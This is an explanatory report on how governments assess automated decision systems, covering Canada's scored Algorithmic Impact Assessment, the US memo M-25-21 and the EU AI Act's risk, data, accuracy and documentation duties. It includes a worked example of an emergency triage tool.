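A project with a raw score of 95, or 56%, is at Level III. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but a 62nd point lowers its score to about 81, or 48%, which moves it down to Level II.

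A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again shortly before launch, and publishes the second version. It must also update the AIA on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Only a new assessment can lower a system's level, even if the department has carried out the duties that come with that level.

### A tool that sorts benefit claims

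Employment and Social Development Canada, the department that runs employment insurance for people who lose their jobs, had a backlog of old claims that might need recalculating. It used a machine learning model to sort them by whether recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that it could close the unchanged claims and prioritise the rest. The department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists the points for each answer on an early version of the questionnaire.

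| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| The programme attracts intense public scrutiny or frequent lawsuits | 3 |
| The decision concerns social assistance | 1 |
| The system replaces a decision a person would otherwise make | 3 |
| The effects are reversible and brief | 2 |
| Little or no impact on rights, health, finances or the environment | 4 |
| The system uses personal information to make decisions about the same people | 6 |
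| The data come from several sources | 4 |
| The department collected the data, which are under federal control and not very sensitive | 4 |
| **Total** | **27** |

The department also earned 27 mitigation points, too few for a deduction. The result was Level II.

Readers can learn little from the score about how well the model worked. The department wrote that recalculation would change about 10% of the claims, and that the model identified unchanged claims "with an accuracy of 90%". It did not define accuracy. If it meant that 90% of the claims the model marked as unchanged were in fact unchanged, picking claims at random would have been just as accurate. A claimant whose benefit should have gone up stood to lose $900 on average, with a median of $300. None of these figures counted toward the score, because the department gave them in a text box explaining its answer of "little to no impact".

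### From level to duties

Some duties depend on the score, but others apply at every level, including testing and monitoring results, consulting the department's lawyers and giving people a way to challenge decisions. The table is based on the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft of the 2025 amendments. The final text numbers its subsections differently, so some details may have changed, but the current guide on peer review gives the same number of experts as the draft.

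| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test data and model for bias before launch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tell people about the system | Plain-language notice | Plain-language notice | Notice with a link to an explanation | Notice with a link to an explanation |
| Explain a refusal to the person affected | General published explanation | Individual reasons | Individual reasons | Individual reasons |
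| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A human decides | A human decides |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required no notice at Level I and no special approval at Levels I and II. It already required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

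At Level II, the claims tool could close a file without an officer looking at it. The department had to post a plain-language notice and give reasons for any denial of a benefit. It also had to have at least one outside expert review the system or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal, though the draft dropped the journal option.

The department reported having a documented process for testing its data for bias, but the process was not public. It had not done a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the federal government's method for checking how a policy affects people of different sexes, ages, ethnic backgrounds and abilities. Since 2023 the directive has required this analysis for systems at Level II and above.

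Peer review is the main outside check on the answers. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells reviewers to first confirm the impact level against the evidence and, if the answers don't match, to stop until the department has dealt with the discrepancy. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before launch. But it chooses the reviewer and may pay for the work, which the guide lists as a possible conflict of interest. A system wrongly scored at Level I doesn't need peer review, so no one outside the department has to check the score.

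### What a single score gets right and wrong

A score makes it harder for a department to choose its own duties. Two departments that give the same answers get the same level, while under Colorado's repealed act each company would have decided for itself how much care was reasonable. Because the answers are public, critics can dispute a particular one, such as the "no" on the employment insurance form to the question of whether the programme's clients, many of them out of work, were particularly vulnerable.

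The arithmetic is harder to defend because it adds up unlike things, so low scores elsewhere can obscure a very serious harm. A system with the maximum for both type of decision and impact, but no points in the other areas, would have 60 points, or 36%, which is Level II. That is an extreme case, since such a system would almost certainly score points for its data too. But data questions carry slightly more weight than impact questions, and a system with the maximum in every area except data would reach only Level III.

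If a project's raw score is between about 86 and 100, the 62nd mitigation point triggers the mitigation deduction and moves the project from Level III to Level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. A department could earn the deduction with no points for consultation, because the other measures offer 67 points. With the deduction, a project needs a raw score of about 151 out of 169 to reach Level IV.

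The Government of Canada instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A department that has never examined how its system affects disabled applicants could therefore get a lower score than one that has looked and found a problem. Requiring the highest-scoring option instead would be more cautious and would give departments a reason to find out the answer.

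Scores from different years are hard to compare. Another employment insurance tool scored 30 points, three more than the backlog tool, but was rated Level I, with no peer review or notice, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. The department probably used a later, longer version of the questionnaire, on which 30 points is a smaller share of the maximum. Irigoyen and colleagues describe a version with 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, compared with 65 and 41 today.

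The score is most useful for deciding which systems to examine more closely. The written explanations, test results and peer review are better evidence of whether a system is safe to use.

### How many departments comply

Anyone can look up the published AIAs on the government's open data portal, but the number of systems that should have one is unknown. Before the government launched its AI register, a Treasury Board official said there was no "full and complete list" of federal AI uses, according to a Canadian Press story carried by Global News.

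The Government of Canada launched its first register of federal AI uses in November 2025, with more than 400 systems from 42 institutions (*Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that 39% of the systems, or about 160, were in production and 44% were in development.

Dividing the number of published AIAs by 160 would not give a compliance rate, because many of the registered systems translate documents, search files or do other work that involves no decisions about people. Some belong to institutions outside the directive, such as the Canada Revenue Agency's system that looks for fraudulent transactions in billions of records. Das and colleagues found that 86% of the systems were for internal use, but internal systems can still fall under the directive, because it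 also protects federal employees. The register's fields, as they describe them, cover a system's developer, users, status and data, but not its impact level.

The register probably also misses systems. Officials assembled it from existing documents, including AIAs, access to information requests and answers to questions in Parliament, so it would omit any tool those documents didn't mention. It lists systems from only 42 of the government's more than 200 departments and agencies. About a quarter of the entries do not specify what data the system uses, and Das and colleagues found that entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its mistakes. The government consulted the public on improving the register between January and March 2026 and planned to report the results in the fall, according to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government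 Commitment*.

The Treasury Board team that oversees the AIA calls it a work in progress, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. The government has repeatedly tightened the rules after periodic reviews. After the third review, in 2023, it widened the directive's scope and added measures on bias testing, explanations and peer review.

Older systems had until 24 June 2026 to meet the 2025 amendments, according to *SCITUS* (Etemad, 2026), a guide to Canadian AI rules from the company Scitus Solutions. The Treasury Board's own staff oversee compliance, so no independent regulator does the job that the ICO did with Snap. Under the 2023 directive, non-compliance could lead to any measure available under the Financial Administration Act, but the 2024 draft deleted that section.

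Veterans Affairs Canada, for example, published its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) online on 17 February. It covers an AI tool that summarises the medical and service records in disability claims. The department tells applicants that staff can approve a claim based on the summary but must read the whole file before refusing one. This protects veterans if the summary leaves out evidence that supports their claim. Decision letters also mention that AI helped to process the application.

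### The American memo on federal agencies

US federal agencies have a comparable duty, but their assessments aren't scored. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memo M-25-21, replacing a 2024 memo that required risk assessments for AI affecting people's rights or safety. The new memo applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, data and likely effects. They had until April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to the budget office and publish a summary. Several agencies published compliance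 plans in the autumn of 2025, but these describe intentions and are not evidence that an agency tested a given system by the deadline.

### The lapsed bill for private developers

Canada tried to extend assessment duties to private companies. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, would have required those responsible for "high-impact" systems to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output. The Act left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. The bill died in January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session.

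Etemad reports that in June 2026 the federal government confirmed it would not introduce a successor. It chose narrower measures under a national strategy called "AI for All", and on 15 June it tabled a privacy bill, C-36. Private developers therefore still have no general federal duty to assess their AI systems, although privacy law and product rules, such as those for medical devices, continue to apply.

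The provinces have filled some of the gap, mostly for public bodies. Ontario passed a law on public sector AI in 2024, but the regulations needed for its AI provisions were still pending in July 2026. Manitoba followed with its own public sector law in June 2026. Quebec's privacy law also covers private companies that use personal information to make automated decisions.

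## What the EU AI Act makes developers of high-risk systems assess

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to identify the risks those systems pose to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and repeat the work for as long as the systems are in use. These duties start in December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and in August 2028 for those in regulated products.

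### How a system becomes high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of what it is for. Annex III of the act lists uses in eight areas.

| Area | Example |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Recognising emotions from people's faces |
| Critical infrastructure | A safety component in an electricity network |
| Education | Marking exams or deciding on admissions |
| Employment | Ranking job applicants |
| Essential services | Credit scoring; ranking emergency patients |
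| Law enforcement | Judging how reliable a piece of evidence is |
| Migration and borders | Helping to examine asylum claims |
| Justice and democracy | Helping a judge interpret the law |

An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to check the product. These products include toys, lifts and medical devices.

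*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the act in July 2026, narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency does not count unless its failure would endanger health or safety. In a lift, a program that groups passengers by floor to shorten the wait is probably not a safety component, but one that detects a worn cable is. The regulation also exempted machinery from the act's main duties, and the European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery rules.

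Some systems used in the Annex III areas are exempt because they pose no significant risk of harm. The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists four possible grounds: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A program that puts CVs into a standard layout would probably qualify. One that ranks the applicants would not, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health or performance at work.

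Developers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies, much as employers in New York City decide whether their software needs an audit. Unlike those employers, a developer must write down its reasons before the system goes on sale, enter the system in an EU database, and show the reasons to a national authority on request. Developers still have an incentive to classify their systems as lower risk. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose their own way of measuring risk and their systems end up in too low a class.

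The European Commission had until February 2026 to publish guidelines with examples. It released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. Under the drafts, keeping a person involved does not take a system out of the high-risk class, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox. In California, by contrast, human involvement can take a system out of the state's category of automated decision-making technology. The law firm Osborne Clarke adds that if one module of a larger system has an Annex III use, the whole system is high-risk.

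Small differences in purpose can determine whether a system is high-risk. In one of the European Commission's examples, software that a health authority uses to invite people to preventive screening, such as mammograms, is high-risk if it also evaluates whether they are eligible. Software that only identifies people who need preventive care is generally not high-risk.

### Article 9, step by step

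Article 9 contains the risk assessment duty. The European Commission's *Article 9* page describes a "continuous iterative process", so a developer can't meet the duty with a single report before launch.

In May 2026, Europe's standards bodies released for comment a draft method for managing these risks, prEN 18228 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). The draft takes several of its definitions from standards for medical devices. It explicitly excludes managing risks to the organisation itself, which addresses the Joint Research Centre's main complaint about the international standards.

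The draft standard requires the developer to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, under a policy from its management, which Article 9 leaves implicit. The draft doesn't give any acceptable levels but refers developers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", meaning what practitioners currently accept as good practice.

**Identifying risks.** The developer looks for known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. The intended purpose includes any use the developer promises in its sales material. If it advertises hiring software as also suitable for deciding promotions, it has to assess that use too. The draft standard separates the hazard from the situation in which it exposes someone to harm. For example, an unbalanced training set is a hazard, but it causes harm only once an employer uses the software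 to reject a qualified woman.

The developer estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Such misuse is any use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Under the draft standard, it can be deliberate or accidental. An example would be a manager using a hiring score to choose whom to make redundant.

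**Adding data from use.** After launch, the developer collects information on how the system performs and evaluates any other risks that come to light.

Developers must reduce risks in the order traditionally used in product safety. They must first change the design as far as technically feasible, then add safeguards, and then give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. They must take into account how much a deployer is likely to know.

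The Act is slightly inconsistent about which risks developers must address. One paragraph requires measures only against the risks identified in intended use, which would leave out misuse. A later paragraph applies the design-first order to all the risks the developer has identified and evaluated. The more sensible reading is that developers must address the risks of misuse too.

**Residual risk.** The residual risk from each hazard must be acceptable, and so must the system's overall residual risk. Several small risks can each be acceptable but add up to an unacceptable overall risk.

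The developer must test the system before launch against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined in advance. This stops a company from choosing a pass mark just below a result it has already seen.

The developer has to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups.

Article 9 covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. This keeps a software company from being responsible for a hospital's staff shortage. Read literally, though, it also excludes severe risks that no design change or warning could reduce, even though such risks ought to stop a launch.

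Companies that already manage risk under another EU law can combine that process with the one the act requires. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws protect people at least as well as the act, so that some of the act's requirements can stop applying. The final list of duties for AI in medical devices, for instance, may therefore be shorter than the one above.

### Data, bias and the use of sensitive information

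Article 10 sets requirements for the data that developers use to train and test a high-risk system. They must document where the data came from and how they labelled and cleaned it, state what they assume it measures, and check whether they have enough of it. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must also suit the place and setting where the system will be used, so hospital records from Sweden may not be enough for a tool sold in Greece.

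Developers must also examine the data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Unlike New York City's law, Article 10 does not prescribe a calculation, so a developer could compare selection rates, error rates or another measure.

A draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, should eventually provide more detail. StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* summarises its scope, which covers bias in data and bias from the design of the algorithm. It includes bias that the developer and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system", which gives companies some say in what counts as bias.

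Testing for ethnic bias requires data on ethnicity, one of the "special categories" of personal data that the GDPR bans organisations from using unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so testing for bias by sex or age is legally easier.

Article 4a, added in July 2026, permits the use of such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The developer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must limit reuse, replace names with codes or protect identities in a similar way, and control who has access. No other party may receive or see the data. The developer must delete the data once the bias is corrected, or when the retention period ends, if that is sooner, and must record why it needed the data.

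Most of these conditions were previously in Article 10, but only developers of high-risk systems could rely on them. Article 4a extends the permission to deployers and to developers of other systems and models, but doesn't require them to look for bias. Article 4a already applies, so developers can test for bias before their other duties begin.

The ban on access by others makes outside checks harder. New York City requires an independent auditor, but under Article 4a a developer could not simply send an auditor its file of applicants' ethnicities. Many European hospitals and employers also do not routinely record ethnicity, so a developer may have no data to test with even when the law permits its use.

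### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Under Article 15, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout its life. The developer must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured. The European Commission's *Article 15* page does not give a minimum.

Robustness means the system copes with errors and faults, for example by switching to a backup. If a system continues to learn after launch, the developer must also deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the data for later decisions. Hiring software that learns from the careers of the people it selected has no data on how well the rejected applicants would have done. If it wrongly rejected women at the start, it may never collect the data needed to correct the mistake.

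The cybersecurity duty covers attacks specific to AI. An attacker may plant misleading examples in the training data, tamper with a ready-made model the developer builds on, craft an input that causes a mistake, or extract confidential information. Since July, a system that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

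The Act requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" against faults but only "appropriately" accurate, and it is unclear how much more money a developer must spend to meet the stronger requirement. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in these provisions.

### How much of the law concerns AI

In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) split the act's rules for high-risk systems (Articles 9 to 15) into 87 separate requirements, which four raters sorted. Only 27 (31%) dealt directly with a risk specific to AI, such as biased training data or people's tendency to trust a machine too much. Another 40 concerned processes and 20 concerned documents.

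| Article | Requirements | About AI-specific risks |
|---|---|---|
| 9: Risk management | 18 | 0 |
| 10: Data | 19 | 11 |
| 11: Technical documentation | 6 | 0 |
| 12: Record-keeping | 8 | 0 |
| 13: Information for deployers | 16 | 2 |
| 14: Human oversight | 12 | 8 |
| 15: Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 8 | 6 |

The zero for Article 9 is less serious than it looks, because the article requires developers to find every foreseeable risk, including AI-specific risks it does not name. Schnitzer and colleagues extracted 40 sources of risk from the other articles and describe them as a minimum. Their list does not explicitly include distribution shift, where conditions change after training and the system becomes less accurate. A developer who treated the list as complete could therefore miss one of the most common ways AI fails.

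The 31% is approximate. All four raters were AI engineers or researchers at the same institution, and they agreed least about which requirements were AI-specific. The figure also gives printing the developer's contact details the same weight as examining the training data for bias. But it still shows that a company could do a lot of work under the act without learning much about its model.

### A worked example: ranking emergency patients

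Suppose a company builds software that gives each adult arriving at a hospital's emergency department a priority from 1 (treat at once) to 5. The software uses the patient's vital signs, symptoms and a nurse's notes. The nurse can change the priority.

Annex III lists emergency triage, which means sorting patients by urgency. Osborne Clarke reports that the draft guidelines expressly include tools that rank patients in an emergency department but exclude tools that book appointments or transcribe calls. The exemption does not apply to the company's software, because the software evaluates people's health and therefore profiles them.

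The tool may also be high-risk as a medical device. A lawyer quoted in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) says this applies to roughly Class IIa devices and above, which an outside body has to approve.

The company obtains records of 50,000 past visits. A panel of doctors finds that 2,000 of these patients were critically ill, and that the nurses on duty had ranked 6% of them too low. Before running any tests, the company decides that its tool may rank at most 5% of critically ill patients too low, both overall and within each ethnic group.

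The safety hazard is missing data. When nobody has measured a patient's blood oxygen, the first version of the tool fills in the average for all patients. A person who is struggling to breathe can then look stable on the screen and deteriorate in the waiting room. In the test, the tool ranks 160 of the 2,000 patients (8%) too low, and 90 of those had no oxygen reading.

The company changes the design so that a patient without a reading goes to the front of the queue for a measurement. All 90 move up, along with 1,440 patients who were not critically ill. Measuring those 1,440 patients, at two minutes each, takes nurses 48 hours over the 50,000 visits, which the company considers a reasonable use of their time.

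The overall error rate is now 3.5%, well within the limit, but the tool ranks 9% of critically ill Black patients too low, which is a bias hazard. This happens because the tool relies heavily on readings from pulse oximeters, the finger clips that measure blood oxygen, which tend to read too high on darker skin.

| Critically ill patients ranked too low | First version | Missing readings fixed | Retrained |
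|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients (200) | 26 (13.0%) | 18 (9.0%) | 9 (4.5%) |
| Other patients (1,800) | 134 (7.4%) | 52 (2.9%) | 54 (3.0%) |
| All (2,000) | 160 (8.0%) | 70 (3.5%) | 63 (3.2%) |

The company could not have found this without data on ethnicity. Because Article 4a bars other parties from accessing this data, the safest arrangement is probably for hospital staff to run the comparison on the hospital's computers and give the company only the totals. The company then retrains the tool to rely less on the oxygen reading and more on breathing rate and other signs. The error rate for Black patients drops to 4.5%, but the tool makes two more errors among other patients.

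Whether the tool now passes depends on how the company wrote its threshold. The measured rate is below 5%, but with only 200 patients in the group, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 8%. Article 9 requires a probabilistic threshold but doesn't specify how certain the developer must be. A careful company would collect more records before launch, or at least tell hospitals about the uncertainty.

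The company then adds safeguards. The software prompts a nurse to recheck every waiting patient after 15 minutes. The instructions give the error rates for each group and warn staff about oximeter readings, and the company trains the nurses who will use the tool.

Suppose that one in ten critically ill patients ranked too low suffers serious harm while waiting, and that the recheck halves that rate. The residual risk is then about 3 expected serious injuries in 50,000 visits, down from 16 with the first version. Nurses working without the tool would be expected to have 12, or 6 if they also used the 15-minute recheck, which is the fair comparison.

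The company also has to assess the combined effect of the measures. The requests for oxygen readings and the recheck prompts might produce so many alerts that nurses start to ignore them. The company can't learn this from old records, so it needs a trial in a working emergency department, which the act permits under certain conditions.

The company should consider the risks to children separately. A heart rate of 70 is normal for an adult but can be a danger sign in a baby, so a tool trained on adults could rank a very sick infant as stable. Blocking entries for anyone under 18 is safer than putting a warning in the manual. The company should also expect staff at a crowded hospital to use low rankings as a reason to send people home, so it could remove the ranking from the screen where they record discharges.

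After launch, the company follows up on what happened to patients. It has to include those who left before seeing a doctor. They have no diagnosis, so leaving them out would make low rankings look safer than they are.

### Can harm to rights be scored like an injury?

The act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but Gasiola and colleagues found that no official document, from the Commission's original impact assessment to its 2025 guidelines, gave a specific method for calculating it.

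Even the probability can be stated in several correct ways, and a company that wanted to look safe would quote the lowest figure. With the finished triage tool, a critically ill patient has a 3.2% chance of being ranked too low. The chance that any given visit involves such an error is about 1 in 800, or 0.13%. The chance that at least one patient comes to serious harm over 50,000 visits is about 96%.

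How developers combine probability with severity can also change the result. Many companies rate each from 1 to 5 and multiply, which gives a very unlikely death (1 × 5) the same score as a near-certain minor delay (5 × 1). Gasiola and colleagues argue that the act implies a severity-first approach, which would rank the death above the delay however unlikely the death is. This approach is better suited to protecting rights, but taken to an extreme it would have developers spend their whole budget on very unlikely disasters.

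Rights such as dignity and a fair trial add a further difficulty. Some legal scholars think that measuring the value of a fundamental right is a contradiction in terms, but Gasiola and colleagues think measurement can work within a broader balancing of harms against a system's purpose. They point out that the act generally bans software that infers workers' emotions but allows it for medical or safety reasons. The same intrusion can therefore be acceptable or not depending on its purpose, whereas a physical injury is equally severe whatever the purpose.

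This difference is real but easy to exaggerate. Purpose also matters in judging injuries, since doctors accept side effects from a drug that they would never accept from a food colouring. Part of the harm to rights can also be counted, and the 9% error rate for Black patients is as solid as any number in product safety.

The comparison with injuries fails when a gain for some people has to make up for a loss to others. Suppose the company has two versions of its triage tool. The first ranks 3.5% of critically ill patients too low, both among Black patients and among the rest, which is 70 people in total. The second ranks 9% of critically ill Black patients and 2% of the rest too low, which is 54 people. The second version scores better on injuries because it puts 16 fewer patients in danger, but anyone who thinks equal treatment matters in itself may well prefer the first. To settle this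 with a single score, the company would have to decide how many injuries equal treatment is worth, which it cannot determine by testing.

So developers can reasonably use numbers to find unequal treatment and compare versions of a system, but they should not combine every group's results into one total. A separate limit for each group, like the 5% in the example, prevents good results for the majority from hiding bad ones for a minority. The draft standard has an annex on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it is informative, so developers don't have to follow it.

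The developer also chooses the limit. If the triage company had set it at 10%, the version that ranked 9% of critically ill Black patients too low would have passed. An inspector who objected would have to argue that 10% was too high given the state of the art, and the best evidence would probably be how often nurses make the same mistake.

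## How EU high-risk assessments are documented and checked

The triage company in the last example set its own 5% limit on dangerous rankings. An inspector can challenge that limit only if the company recorded the limit, when it was set and how the tool performed. The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), therefore makes developers keep several kinds of record.

| Record | What it shows | How long the developer keeps it |
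|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | How the developer built and tested the system | 10 years after the system goes on sale or into use |
| Quality management records | What procedures the company has | 10 years |
| Declaration of conformity | That the developer takes responsibility for compliance | 10 years |
| Logs | What the system did in use | At least six months |
| Database entry | That the system exists, and who supplies it | No set period, but the developer must keep it up to date |
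| Monitoring plan | How the developer will learn of problems after sale | 10 years, as part of the technical documentation |
| Serious incident report | What went wrong in a particular case | No separate period |

The developer writes the technical documentation before the system goes on sale. For the triage tool, the developer would explain where the 50,000 patient records came from, why it chose 5%, and what it changed after the first version failed. The documentation must include dated test reports signed by the people responsible. It is good evidence of what the developer knew and did, but weaker evidence of how the tool will perform in a hospital with different patients.

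Logs are automatic records of a system's operation. The triage tool's logs might hold each patient's readings, the ranking and any change a nurse made. The developer keeps the logs it controls and the hospital keeps the rest. A six-month retention period is short for discrimination cases. If an employer's software rejects an applicant in January and she first suspects bias in September, the employer may already have deleted the log of her application.

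Quality management records cover matters such as data handling, testing and who is accountable for what. They are evidence about the company more than any one product. The developer states in the declaration of conformity that a particular system meets the act's requirements, then adds the CE mark.

Developers of most Annex III systems must also register them in a public EU database. Each entry includes the instructions for use, so outsiders should be able to read the accuracy figures those instructions contain. Police and migration systems go in a section closed to the public, and critical infrastructure systems go in national registers.

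Developers must also register systems they classify as exempt in the EU database, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) shortened the entry. They must still state the ground for the exemption, but no longer have to summarise their reasoning or list the countries where they sell the system. Someone who suspects that a CV-sorting tool was wrongly classified as exempt can look up the stated ground in the database, but not the developer's reasoning.

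### Monitoring and incident reports

After launch, the developer must collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. The 2024 text required the European Commission to write a binding template for the monitoring plan. The 2026 regulation replaced the binding template with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Developers can now fit the plan to their product more easily, but they may get the guidance only three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

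Developers must report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened.

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach affecting people in several EU countries | 2 days after the developer learns of it |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

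For medical devices, the AI Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because the medical device rules already require reports of deaths and injuries.

The reporting deadlines work better for injuries than for discrimination. When a triage tool ranks a dying patient too low, the hospital has a specific event to investigate. Bias in hiring software may go unnoticed for months, and the 15-day reporting period doesn't start until the developer learns of it.

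### Who checks a system before it goes on sale

For most Annex III uses, developers check their own work. The hiring software's developer would confirm that its quality management system meets the act, compare the technical documentation with the requirements, and verify that it had built the software as documented. No outsider has to read the documentation first. The act's preamble justifies this on the grounds that existing certifiers have experience in product safety and these systems pose different risks.

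Biometric systems are the exception, as the text in *Article 43 conformity assessment* sets out.

| System | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems other than biometrics | The developer |
| Biometric systems that fully follow harmonised standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer prefers |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever checks the product under its own safety law |

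If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the biometric system, the market surveillance authority (the public body that oversees products already on sale) takes the notified body's place. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines how the choice of procedure also affects the requirements that the checking bodies must meet.

A notified body reviews the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can also examine the training data and run its own tests. Its certificate lasts up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for a product.

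The triage tool is both an Annex III system and a medical device. Under the 2026 regulation, the company therefore follows the medical device procedure, and the notified body checks the AI requirements at the same time. Bodies that already certify medical devices can do this under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside check by following harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can use that option only if it also follows standards, or specifications the Commission issues in their place, that cover all the act's technical requirements. No full set of these standards or specifications exists yet, so that option is unavailable, as is self-assessment of biometric systems.

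### What inspectors can demand, and the fines

Most Annex III systems reach the market without an outside check, so much depends on later inspections. Market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation and the data used to train and test a system. They can get the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. They can order a developer to fix, withdraw or recall a system, and can also require action on a system that complies with the act but still endangers people.

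Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can ask for the same documents. Since July 2026 they have had to go through the market surveillance authority, though they can still ask a company directly where other laws allow it.

The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, built the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include AI in regulated products. The AI Office can enter business premises, copy records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover until the company cooperates.

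| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited uses of AI | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most duties of developers and deployers | €15 million or 3% |
| Wrong or misleading information given to authorities or notified bodies | €7.5 million or 1% |

The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts for a large company and the lower for a small or medium-sized one. A developer with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million for neglecting risk management, while one with a turnover of €4 million could pay up to €120,000. The 2026 regulation extended the lower cap to "small mid-caps" for everything except prohibited uses. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these as companies with fewer than 750 employees that stay below certain financial limits.

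### The first harmonised standard

A developer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the act, but only with the requirements the standard covers. An authority can still show that the developer falls short of those requirements, but it has to find the evidence. Without a standard, the developer has to argue from the act's general wording that its own method is good enough.

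EN 18286, on quality management, is the only harmonised standard for the act so far. The standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect on 14 October after the EU cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The contents list of the October 2025 draft, in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), includes suppliers, changes to systems, monitoring and incident reports. An annex on consulting people about their fundamental rights is optional.

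EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17, on quality management, so CEN-CENELEC exaggerated when it announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "This standard changes everything." A developer that follows the standard is presumed to have compliant procedures, but not representative data or an acceptable error rate.

Those questions depend on standards that are still drafts. Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, a Luxembourg government list, includes draft standards for risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026.

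To save time, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on some delayed drafts if the public enquiry, the stage for comments, went well. They would then deal with the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A flaw spotted during the enquiry could therefore remain in the version that first gives companies legal protection.

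Outsiders also find it hard to follow the drafting of EU AI standards. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Companies normally have to buy the finished standards.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Regulation 2026/1744 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to its preamble, compliance was more expensive than expected because the standards and guidance were late and some countries were slow to set up their authorities. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the remaining standards are late again.

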